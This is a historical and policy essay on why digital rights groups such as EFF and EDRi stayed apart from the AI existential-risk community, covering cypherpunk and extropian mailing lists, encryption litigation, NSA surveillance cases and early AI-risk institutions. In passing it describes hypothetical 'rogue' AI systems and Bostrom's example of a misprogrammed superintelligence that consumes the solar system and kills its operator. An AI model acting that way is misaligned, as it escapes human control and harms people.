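# Why the digital rights movement and the AI existential risk community developed separately

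## The two movements and how their separation can be judged

Since about 2000, the digital rights movement and the AI existential risk community have both warned that computing could do great harm to the public. The digital rights movement consists of advocacy groups that defend privacy, free expression and due process in computing and online, mainly against states and companies. The AI existential risk community consists of researchers, campaigners and funders whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The two groups have offices in some of the same cities and lobby some of the same legislatures, but for most of this period they have had largely separate donors and staff and have run few joint campaigns.

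### The digital rights movement

The best-known American group is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990 and based in San Francisco. It describes its methods as impact litigation (lawsuits that aim to set a precedent), policy analysis, grassroots activism and developing technology. It employs more than 100 people, including lawyers, activists and technologists. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, EFF filed 46 amicus briefs (arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the case) that year. It also maintains software, including Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that blocks trackers and has about four million users.

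The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, do related legal and policy work. In Europe the main body is European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network founded in 2002. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, including EFF, EPIC, Access Now, Privacy International and the German hacker group Chaos Computer Club, plus 12 affiliates and 9 observers. Most of the 20 people in EDRi's Brussels office are policy advisers or campaign and communications staff. None of the listed organisations has extinction from AI as its main concern. Inexperience with alliances doesn't explain this, since in 2025 EDRi joined more than 500 groups in opposing cuts to European protections for labour, the environment and digital rights.

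In *Building Our Future Together*, EFF's new executive director described the future to avoid as one "controlled through fear, surveillance, and centralized power" (Ozer, 2026). The phrase reflects a particular threat model, a term from computer security for a statement of who or what could do harm, to whom, by what means, and which defence would work. In this model, the source of harm is nearly always an institution, such as a police force that reads messages without a warrant or a company that sells people's locations. The defences are courts, privacy statutes and encryption.

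EFF treats AI the same way. It calls AI technologies "general-purpose tools" and advises lawmakers to look at who uses them, which products they use and how. To address the concern that AI speeds up privacy violations, EFF proposes two measures that don't depend on how capable the AI is: a comprehensive privacy law and an end to the data broker loophole, which lets the US government buy personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

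### The AI existential risk community

For this second group, the AI system itself can be the source of harm. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff list the dangers the group's members emphasise: biological weapons, cyber warfare, attacks on physical and financial infrastructure, manipulation of people, and "rogue" systems that no one controls. Only some of these require a human attacker. Everyone is a potential victim, and the defences are technical research on making AI do what people intend (called alignment) and limits on how companies develop it.

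One of the oldest organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under the name Singularity Institute for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark, dates from 2014 and does more public campaigning. Campos and Schiff trace much of the common culture to rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism is a subculture, centred on the web forum LessWrong, that tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good.

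Typical staff are philosophers, AI researchers and policy analysts, and many of the researchers work inside AI companies. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the total at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical jobs and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar jobs. These are one person's estimates from staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, and they cover "AI safety" broadly, which includes people who seldom think about extinction. They are still useful as a rough guide to the field's size, which is small, at perhaps ten times the staff of EFF alone.

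*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Litigation is not among them. Campos and Schiff write that policy work grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They also describe a lasting disagreement over strategy. Some members want to halt advanced AI development until a technical solution is in sight, while others think safety work at the leading companies does more good. A digital rights group that dealt with "the AI safety people" could therefore hear quite different demands from different members.

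### Why the AI ethics field is a third group

Most published discussion of a split in AI politics is about a different pair, AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics covers academic and advocacy work on bias, accountability and the present harms of AI. Campos and Schiff treat it as distinct from the groups focused on extreme risks, with branches in philosophy, sociology, information science and other disciplines. They judge that the extreme-risk groups "largely failed to form coalitions" with AI ethics and kept close ties with the AI industry, although the goals of AI ethics made it a more natural ally.

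This is weak evidence about EFF and EDRi, even though AI ethicists also object to surveillance and EDRi has a programme on AI. Scholars have measured the distance between safety and ethics from research papers, which don't capture the work of litigators who write briefs. Some of the bitterest quarrels between ethicists and safety researchers are about who got support when they left Google, and digital rights lawyers had no particular stake in those. The policy aims can also differ. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, set out in 2022 to start a "Slow AI" movement, whereas EFF wants room for new developers to build models that compete with those of the large companies.

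*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the division between AI ethics and AI safety a false binary, and compares the stereotype of each camp with where the two actually differ and agree. If the division is only a rough guide to ethicists and safety researchers, it is an even rougher guide to the digital rights movement. A statement by an AI ethicist is direct evidence about that movement only when the speaker represents a digital rights group or such a group adopted the statement.

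### Five possible explanations

Why, then, did the two develop separately? Five explanations are worth testing, and they should leave different traces in the record.

The simplest explanation is that their threat models differ. The digital rights movement fears governments with too much information, while the AI existential risk community fears machines that no government can control, so the two have little reason to meet. Their time horizons also differ. The scenarios EDRi drew up for its 2025–2030 strategy look five years ahead, while much writing on existential risk is about systems more capable than any yet built. If this explanation is right, the groups should cooperate when the danger is an institution using AI and separate again when the danger is the AI itself. The 2026 joint letters on government surveillance are an obvious case to check.

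Funding may also help explain the separation. EFF relies on its members, with some help from foundations and companies. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom has thousands of donors and takes no money from governments or Big Tech, according to its *Annual report 2025*. The AI existential risk community has leaned on a few very rich people, and its main grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Donors can separate groups through the work they choose to fund and through their own reputations. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in its early days, and ten years later EFF sued Musk and two federal bodies over the privacy of millions of people. The funding explanation would be stronger if joint work appeared soon after someone offered to pay for it, and weaker if groups with a common funder still ignored each other.

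Professions and friendships may matter more than either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* portrays researchers in London and the Bay Area who work, live and date within one circle, often near their funders. (Transformer's own main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.) Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone already known. The article is mainly about distance from universities, but it is reasonable to infer that privacy lawyers are also strangers to this circle. Physical distance cannot be the obstacle, because EFF is also in San Francisco. Evidence that contact between the movements depended on a few people who knew both, and stopped when they moved on, would support this explanation.

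Rhetoric may also have kept the two movements apart. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, issued a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. EFF's account of its own AI work begins with "cutting through the hype". People who have spent careers opposing emergency powers may well distrust any appeal to catastrophe, whatever its merits. This distrust is hard to distinguish from a difference in threat models, since a person who calls extinction talk hype usually also thinks the risk is small. One sign that the rhetoric itself was the obstacle would be a group that supported a measure but refused to sign a letter for it until the word "extinction" was removed.

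The last explanation is that the two movements want conflicting policy tools. Proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe include know-your-customer rules, which require providers of computing power to identify their customers and keep records that the state can request. Other proposals would restrict open weights, the publication of a trained model's numerical parameters so that anyone can run or change it. The customer rules look like surveillance to a digital rights lawyer, the publication restrictions look like censorship, and both could help large companies shut out competitors. EFF has opposed laws with popular aims on such grounds before. It fought California's 2022 design code for children's online services because the code required businesses to judge whether the content they host is harmful to children. If this explanation is right, digital rights groups should object to particular clauses,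 and their opposition should fade when legislators remove those clauses.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and one can contribute to another. For example, a funder who hires philosophers will end up with a threat model shaped by philosophy. Dates help to separate the explanations. Open Philanthropy began its AI programme in 2016, so its grants cannot explain any distance between the movements that already existed in 2010, though differences in threat models and social circles could.

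### A test for coalition cost

Separate development need not have cost anyone anything. Specialisation has its uses, and two groups that pursue different goods may do better apart. A coalition cost is a policy result that a group lost or saw weakened, or an argument or skill that it lacked, because the other group was absent or opposed. To claim one for a particular law or campaign, a critic has to answer three questions:

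1. Was the other group in fact absent, or opposed?
2. Did its position plausibly matter to the result?
3. What else explains the result?

The answer to the first question is usually on record, in lists of supporters, letters to committees or published statements. A group's absence from these records is harder to interpret, because the group may have declined an invitation or never heard of the bill. If EFF opposes a bill and the bill dies, that is a loss for its sponsors but a win for EFF. Earlier contact would have reduced the sponsors' loss only if both sides could have accepted some version of the text.

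California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015 shows how hard the other two questions are to answer. The law requires state police to get a warrant before they read people's electronic information. EFF sponsored it with the ACLU of Northern California and the state's newspaper publishers, and technology companies supported it. Suppose the publishers had stayed away and the bill had failed. Evidence that their absence was to blame might be a legislator who had asked for their view, a close vote, or a veto message on a point they could have answered. One would also have to rule out police lobbying, the governor's own preferences, and the chance that the bill would have failed anyway, as bills often do. Such records rarely settle the matter, so most findings that a missing ally hurt a campaign will be judgements of likelihood.

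Missing skills are somewhat easier to assess. An AI research institute without litigators can hire some, and a privacy group can consult a machine learning professor. A missing skill counts as a harm of the movements' separation if the group had no ready substitute and its case was visibly weaker as a result.

### Whether mixed coalitions win more often

Political scientists have studied whether alliances of unlike groups get better results, which bears on the second question. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It tested whether coalitions whose members had more varied interests, such as business associations alongside non-governmental organisations, got more of what they wanted. More diverse coalitions did significantly better on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but worse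 on issues that attracted few. Junk reasons that when many lobbyists are active, politicians fear a backlash and so value broad support, and unlike partners have more reason to overcome the difficulties of working together.

The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied an earlier stage of lawmaking, when a committee of the US Congress decides whether to take up a bill. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* reports his results, based on groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees more often took up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things equal, and campaign contributions had no detectable association with whether a committee took up a bill. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and read varied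 support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages. The association between varied support and committee action was stronger when different parties controlled different branches of government, which is when a bill's survival is most in doubt.

A study of US regulators complicates this. Maraam Dwidar analysed comments that groups had co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. The Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) reports that agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with varied kinds of organisation, and that coalitions had more influence when the issue drew little attention, the reverse of Junk's pattern. This may be because officials who draft technical rules want information while elected politicians want political cover, but the two studies also differ in country,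 institution and measure.

These findings are correlations. Groups choose which bills to join, and a proposal that is already likely to succeed may attract a wider range of allies. It is also unclear how much diversity an alliance of EFF and the Future of Life Institute would add. Both are non-profits concerned with technology, so a measure that contrasts business with non-governmental organisations might barely register the difference between them, while Lorenz's, which distinguishes social causes, might register more. This research therefore gives modest support to the claim that the separation hurt a heavily lobbied bill in a legislature, but Junk's evidence counts against the same claim about an obscure bill.

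## Shared mailing lists in the 1990s: cypherpunks and extropians

In the 1990s, some of the people who shaped the two movements wrote to each other on two email lists. Cypherpunks discussed how to protect privacy with cryptography. Extropians discussed life extension, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and other ways technology might transform human life.

### Who was on the lists

Tim May, a physicist who had retired from Intel at 34, and the programmer Eric Hughes started the cypherpunks in 1992. The journalist Steven Levy reported in *Crypto Rebels* (1993) that the group's mailing list soon carried more than 50 messages a day. Members swapped gossip and code, and some built remailers, which forward email without revealing who sent it. An early meeting took place at a software company co-founded by John Gilmore. He was a direct link to the digital rights movement, as EFF credits him with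 co-creating both the cypherpunks and EFF itself.

The extropians began with a magazine, *Extropy*. Max More and T.O. Morrow printed 50 copies of the first issue in 1988, and the email list followed in 1991, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay from 2000. At the group's first conference, in 1994, the computer scientist Hans Moravec gave a keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, according to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. Extropians were also strongly libertarian. McClellan (1995) wrote in *The Tomorrow People*, a British newspaper article, that extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

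These politics made it easy to belong to both lists. In November 1993 a reader of the extropians list asked what its members should do about government. May replied with his 1988 essay, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, and pointed newcomers to the cypherpunks list. He argued that once people could do business in secret, states would struggle to tax or regulate them and might even collapse. He called this a "crypto phase change" and preferred the term to "Singularity", other extropians' word for a sudden leap in technology. May expected encryption to transform society, with machine intelligence playing little part.

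Several other people wrote to both lists, including Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption program PGP; Wei Dai, who proposed a digital currency to the cypherpunks in 1998 and later wrote about AI risk on LessWrong; and Nick Szabo, who designed digital money and contracts that software would enforce. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes all three among its notable extropians, a list taken from Wikipedia. It also includes Julian Assange, who posted to the cypherpunks too, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became two of the most influential writers on existential risk.

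The number of people on both lists at once is harder to establish. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996), May recalled that the extropians list had been the busier of the two for most of 1993, and that he and Perry Metzger, who was also on both, had left it by early 1994. Wilson (1994) forwarded *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* to the cypherpunks, which shows just 24 messages in nearly two weeks. In January 1996, May guessed that "perhaps a dozen or so" of the cypherpunks list's several hundred subscribers still subscribed to the extropians list.

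The extropians list later recovered. Its surviving archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over about eight years, or roughly 45 a day. The archive is missing the list's first years, when its overlap with the cypherpunks list was probably greatest. A long-standing member told Yudkowsky in 1999 that the early list had been open only to paying members and that nobody had archived it.

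### The fight over exporting encryption

The cypherpunks' main political opponent was the US government, which classed encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Americans could legally use strong encryption at home. But Levy explained that companies such as Microsoft and Apple found it unprofitable to make a separate, weaker version for foreigners, so the export rules also weakened the products that Americans bought.

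In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear activist, released PGP for free because he feared that the government would one day outlaw cryptography. By his account, PGP was overseas the next day.

Officials and their supporters gave serious reasons for controlling cryptography. Bobby Inman, a director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in the 1970s, suggested that his agency might control it as the Department of Energy controlled nuclear weapons. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning warned that networks closed to court-ordered wiretaps would become sanctuaries for organised crime and terrorists. She spoke favourably of a scheme in which users would deposit their secret keys with a third party, who would give them to the police if a judge ordered it. The security specialist Donn Parker went further, telling Levy "I don't think society can survive" if people used encryption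 to its full extent.

Early in the movement's history, digital rights advocates heard claims of danger to society used to argue for surveillance and secrecy. This may be one reason they later distrusted such claims.

The cypherpunks answered mainly that control would fail. Hughes wrote that software "can't be destroyed" and that no one could shut down a widely dispersed system. May conceded that many of the government's fears were valid, and that people could even use anonymous markets to sell assassinations, but he thought encryption would spread anyway. To stop it, a government would have to ban unapproved encryption and inspect data on demand, which he regarded as police-state measures. He saw no chance of winning through politics. He listed lawsuits among the ways to fight government plans but said they were "not my specialty".

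### Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice

EFF's specialty was lawsuits. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code (the program's text as a programmer writes it) filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to "export" the code, a paper explaining it and a set of instructions in English. The rules counted posting code on the internet as export. EFF put together a legal team and sued on his behalf in February 1995.

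The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes the rulings that followed. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled, for the first time, that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she found the licensing rules unconstitutional. The government had just moved responsibility for the rules to the Department of Commerce, and in August 1997 she struck down the department's version as well.

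In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) treated the rules as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, set no deadline once an application reached the president, and allowed no appeal to a court.

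The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until another program has translated it into object code, the form that machines run. Fletcher also argued that if any practical function removed free speech protection, people would lose that protection whenever they gave a computer voice commands.

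Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but thought most people want it for what it does. He saw the export rules as aimed at a tool, and thought Bernstein should have argued that they violated his own rights as a scholar instead of challenging the rules as a whole. A federal judge in Ohio had reasoned similarly in 1998, though an appeals court reversed that decision in 2000.

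Fletcher also limited the ruling. "We do not hold that all software is expressive", she wrote, and she expressed no opinion on object code. Earlier cases had suggested that the government may block a publication that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. The government had not claimed that Snuffle would cause such damage, and she left that exception alone.

An order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew this narrow opinion in September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government loosened its rules on publishing encryption software. Bernstein still objected to the remaining rules, but in 2003 Patel held that he no longer had standing to sue.

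### The lesson that digital rights groups took from it

Digital rights groups concluded from these events that controls on publishing code are futile, as the cypherpunks had argued, and unconstitutional, as the lawyers had. EFF describes the case as "establishing code as speech" and attributes the export rules to "fear-mongering, techno-ignorant reasons". Cindy Cohn, who argued the appeal and later led EFF, told Plutopia News Network in *Cindy Cohn* in 2026 that freeing encryption was among the most important victories for digital civil liberties.

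The lesson was sound as a guide to policy in one respect. EFF wanted people to be able to publish encryption software without asking the government, and the rules did change. But the record does not fully support either half of the lesson. The constitutional half depends on Patel's rulings, which do not bind other courts, and on an appeal opinion that the court withdrew. That opinion protected text written for people to read, so it would have been uncertain support in later disputes over open weights.

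The claim of futility is also too strong. The controls failed to keep PGP in the United States, but by Levy's account they kept strong encryption out of ordinary products, and only the most motivated people added their own. If the rules had achieved nothing, EFF would have had much less reason to sue. The controls slowed mass adoption but could not keep a short, finished program away from a determined user.

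### What extropians said about machine intelligence

The extropians argued about whether the same reasoning applied to superhuman AI, which might be neither short nor finished. Many of them had begun as enthusiasts for superhuman AI. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. In a message that Finney answered in November 1996, Yudkowsky proposed a pamphlet to spread the "Singularity meme".

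By October 2000 Yudkowsky's circle had an organisation, the Singularity Institute, which hoped to build such an AI. That month Eugene Leitl, an extropian at the University of Munich, alarmed other members with his warnings about self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky asked what he proposed to do about it. In the thread that followed, *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, the participants discussed many of the same issues as later debates on AI regulation.

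Brian Atkins (2000), a director of the institute, applied the cypherpunk argument to AI. He predicted that there would be no "Turing Police" to hunt down dangerous AI projects, and asked whether the government would watch every line of code that every hacker typed in an "era of super-strong encryption and electronic privacy (we hope)". James Rogers (2000) opposed regulation on principle and considered it fruitless, but he feared that someone would do something "fantastically stupid" with AI and thought an arms race between governments was plausible. He had suggested that developers limit an AI's resources until they had contingency plans.

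Although Finney had helped to build anonymity tools, Finney (2000) was less sure that controls would fail. He stressed that he was not recommending restrictions, but he thought a secret network of hackers would be unlikely to succeed in building a new AI. The task would be "orders of magnitude more difficult" than existing open-source projects, and the reward would be distant and uncertain. In an earlier message, he had predicted that AI would improve slowly and in public view, so a frightened society might well impose limits in time.

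Leitl (2000) favoured restraint with a few technologies that could turn a small decision into a global disaster. He admitted enforcement would be oppressive and violent, and that beyond an early point it would do more harm than good. He did not want to regulate AI yet, partly because he thought even perfect software could not exceed human ability on the hardware of the day. For the time being, he hoped professionals would regulate themselves, and he praised the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, for making a start.

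Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want. A 2004 post to SL4, a mailing list he had founded, appears to be his and refers to having been "so mistaken earlier in my life" about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Without that assumption, someone had to design a superintelligence to be good. The change was under way by 2001, when the extropians' fifth conference included a session on "Ensuring Friendly Super Intelligence". Reason's *Live from Extro-5* reports that the Singularity Institute had written guidelines on the subject.

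Bostrom came to give much more weight to the dangers of new technology, but he kept his hopes for it. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, published a paper on existential risks in 2002, and was still writing in favour of human enhancement in 2005.

Others on the list were unconvinced. In 2002 Finney said that, as far as he knew, mainstream AI researchers had not endorsed Yudkowsky's plan for building AI within a few years. He expected severe challenges from nanotechnology and biotechnology to come first.

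### How much the shared membership proves

Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who spent two decades on EFF's board and became its chairman emeritus, had the clearest ties to both camps. EFF's biography also lists him as a board member of the Foresight Institute and a founding faculty member of Singularity University, a school devoted to rapidly changing technology. LittleSis, a user-edited database, calls him a "transhumanist", meaning someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits. His affiliations are better evidence than that label. They show that EFF's leadership included someone at home among futurists, but not that he feared an AI catastrophe. EFF describes his task as keeping it ahead on the "civil rights implications" of new technologies.

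Most digital rights lawyers had no such connection. Cohn came to EFF because she had befriended some of its founders as a young lawyer in San Francisco, not through an interest in technology, according to Willamette Week's *Cindy Cohn's Privacy's Defender Describes a 30-Year Career* (2026). The groups that supported Bernstein in the Ninth Circuit included EPIC, the ACLU, Human Rights Watch and the National Association of Manufacturers, but no extropian organisation. The cypherpunks reached lawyers by bringing them cases. Gilmore, for example, fought the NSA over secret cryptography manuals with the help of Lee Tien, who later represented Bernstein. Extropians worried about superintelligence in 2000 had no similar case to bring to a lawyer, since their concern involved no banned program or refused licence.

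The overlap is therefore good evidence that some technologists in each movement knew the other's ideas, but weak evidence that the movements were ever one. It also counts against two possible explanations for their separation, at least in these early years. Large donors cannot have pulled the groups apart, because the extropians had none. In a comment on Roots of Progress, More recalled that their movement came before Silicon Valley gave millions to its successors. A clash over policy tools cannot have divided them either, since even Leitl, the most alarmed participant in the October 2000 thread, did not yet want the state to regulate AI. The groups already differed in what they feared and in whether they had any reason to seek legal help.

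## Two different threats, 2000 to 2012

Between 2000 and 2012, each movement settled on the dangers it would focus on. Digital rights groups fought surveillance programmes and copyright bills, mostly in the courts and in Congress. People worried about superintelligence founded their first institutions and developed their arguments that the subject mattered more than almost anything else.

### Surveillance after September 2001

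President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act on October 26, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It gave the Federal Bureau of Investigation more power to collect records such as library loans and internet use. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC all campaigned against parts of the act, and they had allies in Congress. When it came up for renewal in December 2005, bipartisan concern about privacy delayed the Senate vote.

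That same week, on December 16, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau reported in the *New York Times* that Bush had secretly allowed the NSA to monitor, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people inside the United States. Nearly a dozen current and former officials told them about the programme. They said the NSA was monitoring up to 500 people in the country at any one time, and that the total since the programme began may have run into the thousands. The reporting won a 2006 Pulitzer Prize.

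The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) ordinarily required a warrant from a secret court for this kind of eavesdropping. The court approved 1,754 warrants in 2004 and had refused very few over the years. Officials said they sometimes needed to start monitoring large batches of numbers at once, and credited the programme with helping to uncover a plot against the Brooklyn Bridge. Critics replied that the court could approve an emergency wiretap within hours.

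Days after the September 11 attacks, John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written that the government might be justified in taking measures that would look like infringements of liberty in less troubled times. Digital rights lawyers now had a recent example of officials using a real catastrophe to justify secret, legally doubtful conduct.

### Hepting v. AT&T and Jewel v. NSA

A week after the first report, the *Times* added that telephone companies had given the NSA "backdoor access" to streams of communications, according to EFF's timeline of the affair. The Daily Journal's *Up Against Big Brother* reports that EFF's lawyers were already preparing a class action when Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came to them in January 2006. Klein had documents showing that AT&T sent copies of internet traffic to a secret room in San Francisco that the NSA controlled.

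EFF filed *Hepting v. AT&T* on January 31, 2006, and more than 50 similar suits against telephone companies followed that spring. The government intervened and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence on national security grounds and sometimes end a case. In July the trial judge refused to dismiss the suit. EPIC filed a brief in support of EFF, warning that the customers' privacy claims could otherwise become "effectively unreviewable".

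Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008, which allowed the attorney general to have such suits dismissed by certifying in secret that the surveillance had not happened, was legal, or had the president's authorisation. By EFF's account, a judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of other cases in June 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear EFF's appeal in October 2012. The same act created Section 702 of FISA, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. This surveillance also collects Americans' messages.

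The act protected the companies but left claims against the government intact, so in September 2008 EFF sued the NSA and the officials responsible, on behalf of Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers. EFF's Kevin Bankston told The Register (2008) that the new target was "the people who designed and implemented the program". *Jewel v. NSA* challenged the bulk collection of telephone records and internet metadata (such as who emailed whom) as well as the interception of messages on AT&T's cables.

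### Why courts wanted a concrete injury

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a concrete and personal injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In 2010 the trial judge dismissed *Jewel* because its plaintiffs seemed to have no injury that set them apart from other citizens.

An appeals court reversed this decision in December 2011. McKeown (2011) wrote in *Jewel v. National Security Agency* that a harm can be widely shared and still concrete, giving the example of interference with the voting rights of large numbers of people. Jewel had described specific equipment in a specific AT&T building and alleged that her own messages passed through it. At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true.

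Proving them was much harder. In 2007 another appeals court had rejected an ACLU challenge to the wiretapping programme because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers with clients overseas, could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. Jewel later ran into the same obstacle, as McKeown had warned she might. EFF produced AT&T's documents, testimony from former NSA staff and a leaked report whose authenticity Edward Snowden confirmed. The courts still held that the plaintiffs could not prove the NSA had spied on them in particular, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2022.

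The Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), which the justices heard in October 2012, set out how certain a future injury has to be. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 on the day it became law. They dealt with people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, and some had begun taking costly precautions. By five votes to four, the court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The majority counted five guesses in the plaintiffs' argument:

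1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 and not some other power.
3. The secret court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own messages would be among those intercepted.

The plaintiffs' spending on precautions did not help, because people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a hypothetical harm. The majority acknowledged that a "substantial risk" had been enough in some earlier cases, but thought these plaintiffs did not meet that standard either. In his dissent in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), Breyer argued that the interception was as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense. Because the court decided the case on standing, it did not rule on whether Section 702 was constitutional (UC Davis School of Law, *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court*).

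If someone had asked EFF in 2012 to sue an AI laboratory over the risk of extinction, the plaintiff would have had to show that somebody would build a superintelligence, that it would have dangerous goals, that nobody would stop it, and that this laboratory's work would be to blame. A lawyer whose clients were suspected of terrorism could not meet the test, so this plaintiff would have had no chance. Even Breyer's more generous approach relied on common sense about how governments behave, and common sense is a poor basis for predicting how a machine that nobody has built would behave.

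The standing rules also affected which skills a litigation group needed. The cases that survived longest had named customers as plaintiffs, a whistleblower, and a room at a known address. EFF became good at finding plaintiffs and evidence of this kind, but neither existed for superintelligence.

### The campaign against SOPA and PIPA

The digital rights movement won its biggest victory of the period in Congress, where it didn't need an injured plaintiff as it would in a lawsuit. It opposed two bills introduced in 2011, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate, which targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films, music and other goods. SOPA would have let the attorney general seek court orders requiring internet providers to block such sites, search engines to remove links to them, and payment and advertising companies to stop dealing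 with them.

Film studios and record companies had a real grievance, because American courts could seldom reach the people who ran these sites. EFF and its allies answered that the orders would also suppress lawful speech, and that blocking would weaken the security of the internet's address system. They could cite the mistaken seizure of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog. Federal agents took its web address in 2010 over alleged copyright infringement and returned it a year later without charging anyone.

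On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia shut down for 24 hours to protest SOPA and PIPA, and thousands of other sites joined in. Google reported more than seven million signatures on its petition. Within two days, the Senate majority leader had postponed the vote on PIPA, and SOPA's sponsor had put off further work on his bill. Congress passed neither. Several days before the protest, the sponsors had offered to drop or reconsider site blocking, but the protest went ahead anyway. Opposition to a bill can therefore continue after legislators give way on its most disputed clause, although these bills still contained other provisions that EFF disliked.

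Digital rights groups were campaigning against a future harm, since neither bill was yet law. Standing rules therefore cannot fully explain why they left superintelligence alone. In this campaign they had a bill to read, a past seizure to cite and a vote to stop, but in 2012 they had nothing equivalent for superintelligence. They also did not need help from people who feared superintelligence, so the separation did not hurt them in this campaign.

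### The first institutions for AI risk

Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but it was soon working mainly on how to make one safe. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and began holding an annual conference the next year, with early support from the investor Peter Thiel.

The most influential early statement of the wider concern was an academic paper, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and defined an existential risk as one that is both global and beyond recovery. A ten-year "Nazi-style Reich" would be extremely horrible, but he classed it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, but said even 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake.

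Among the sudden disasters on his list, Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. The fault lies in the goal its makers gave it, not in malice or misuse. Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help with other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

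In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject an academic base. Its researchers were mostly philosophers and scientists. The institute also sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. New readers learned to put probabilities on their beliefs and to distrust their intuitions about large numbers, and many of them went on to worry about AI. These organisations produced papers and essays and recruited people who found the arguments convincing. They had no clients and did not need to go to court.

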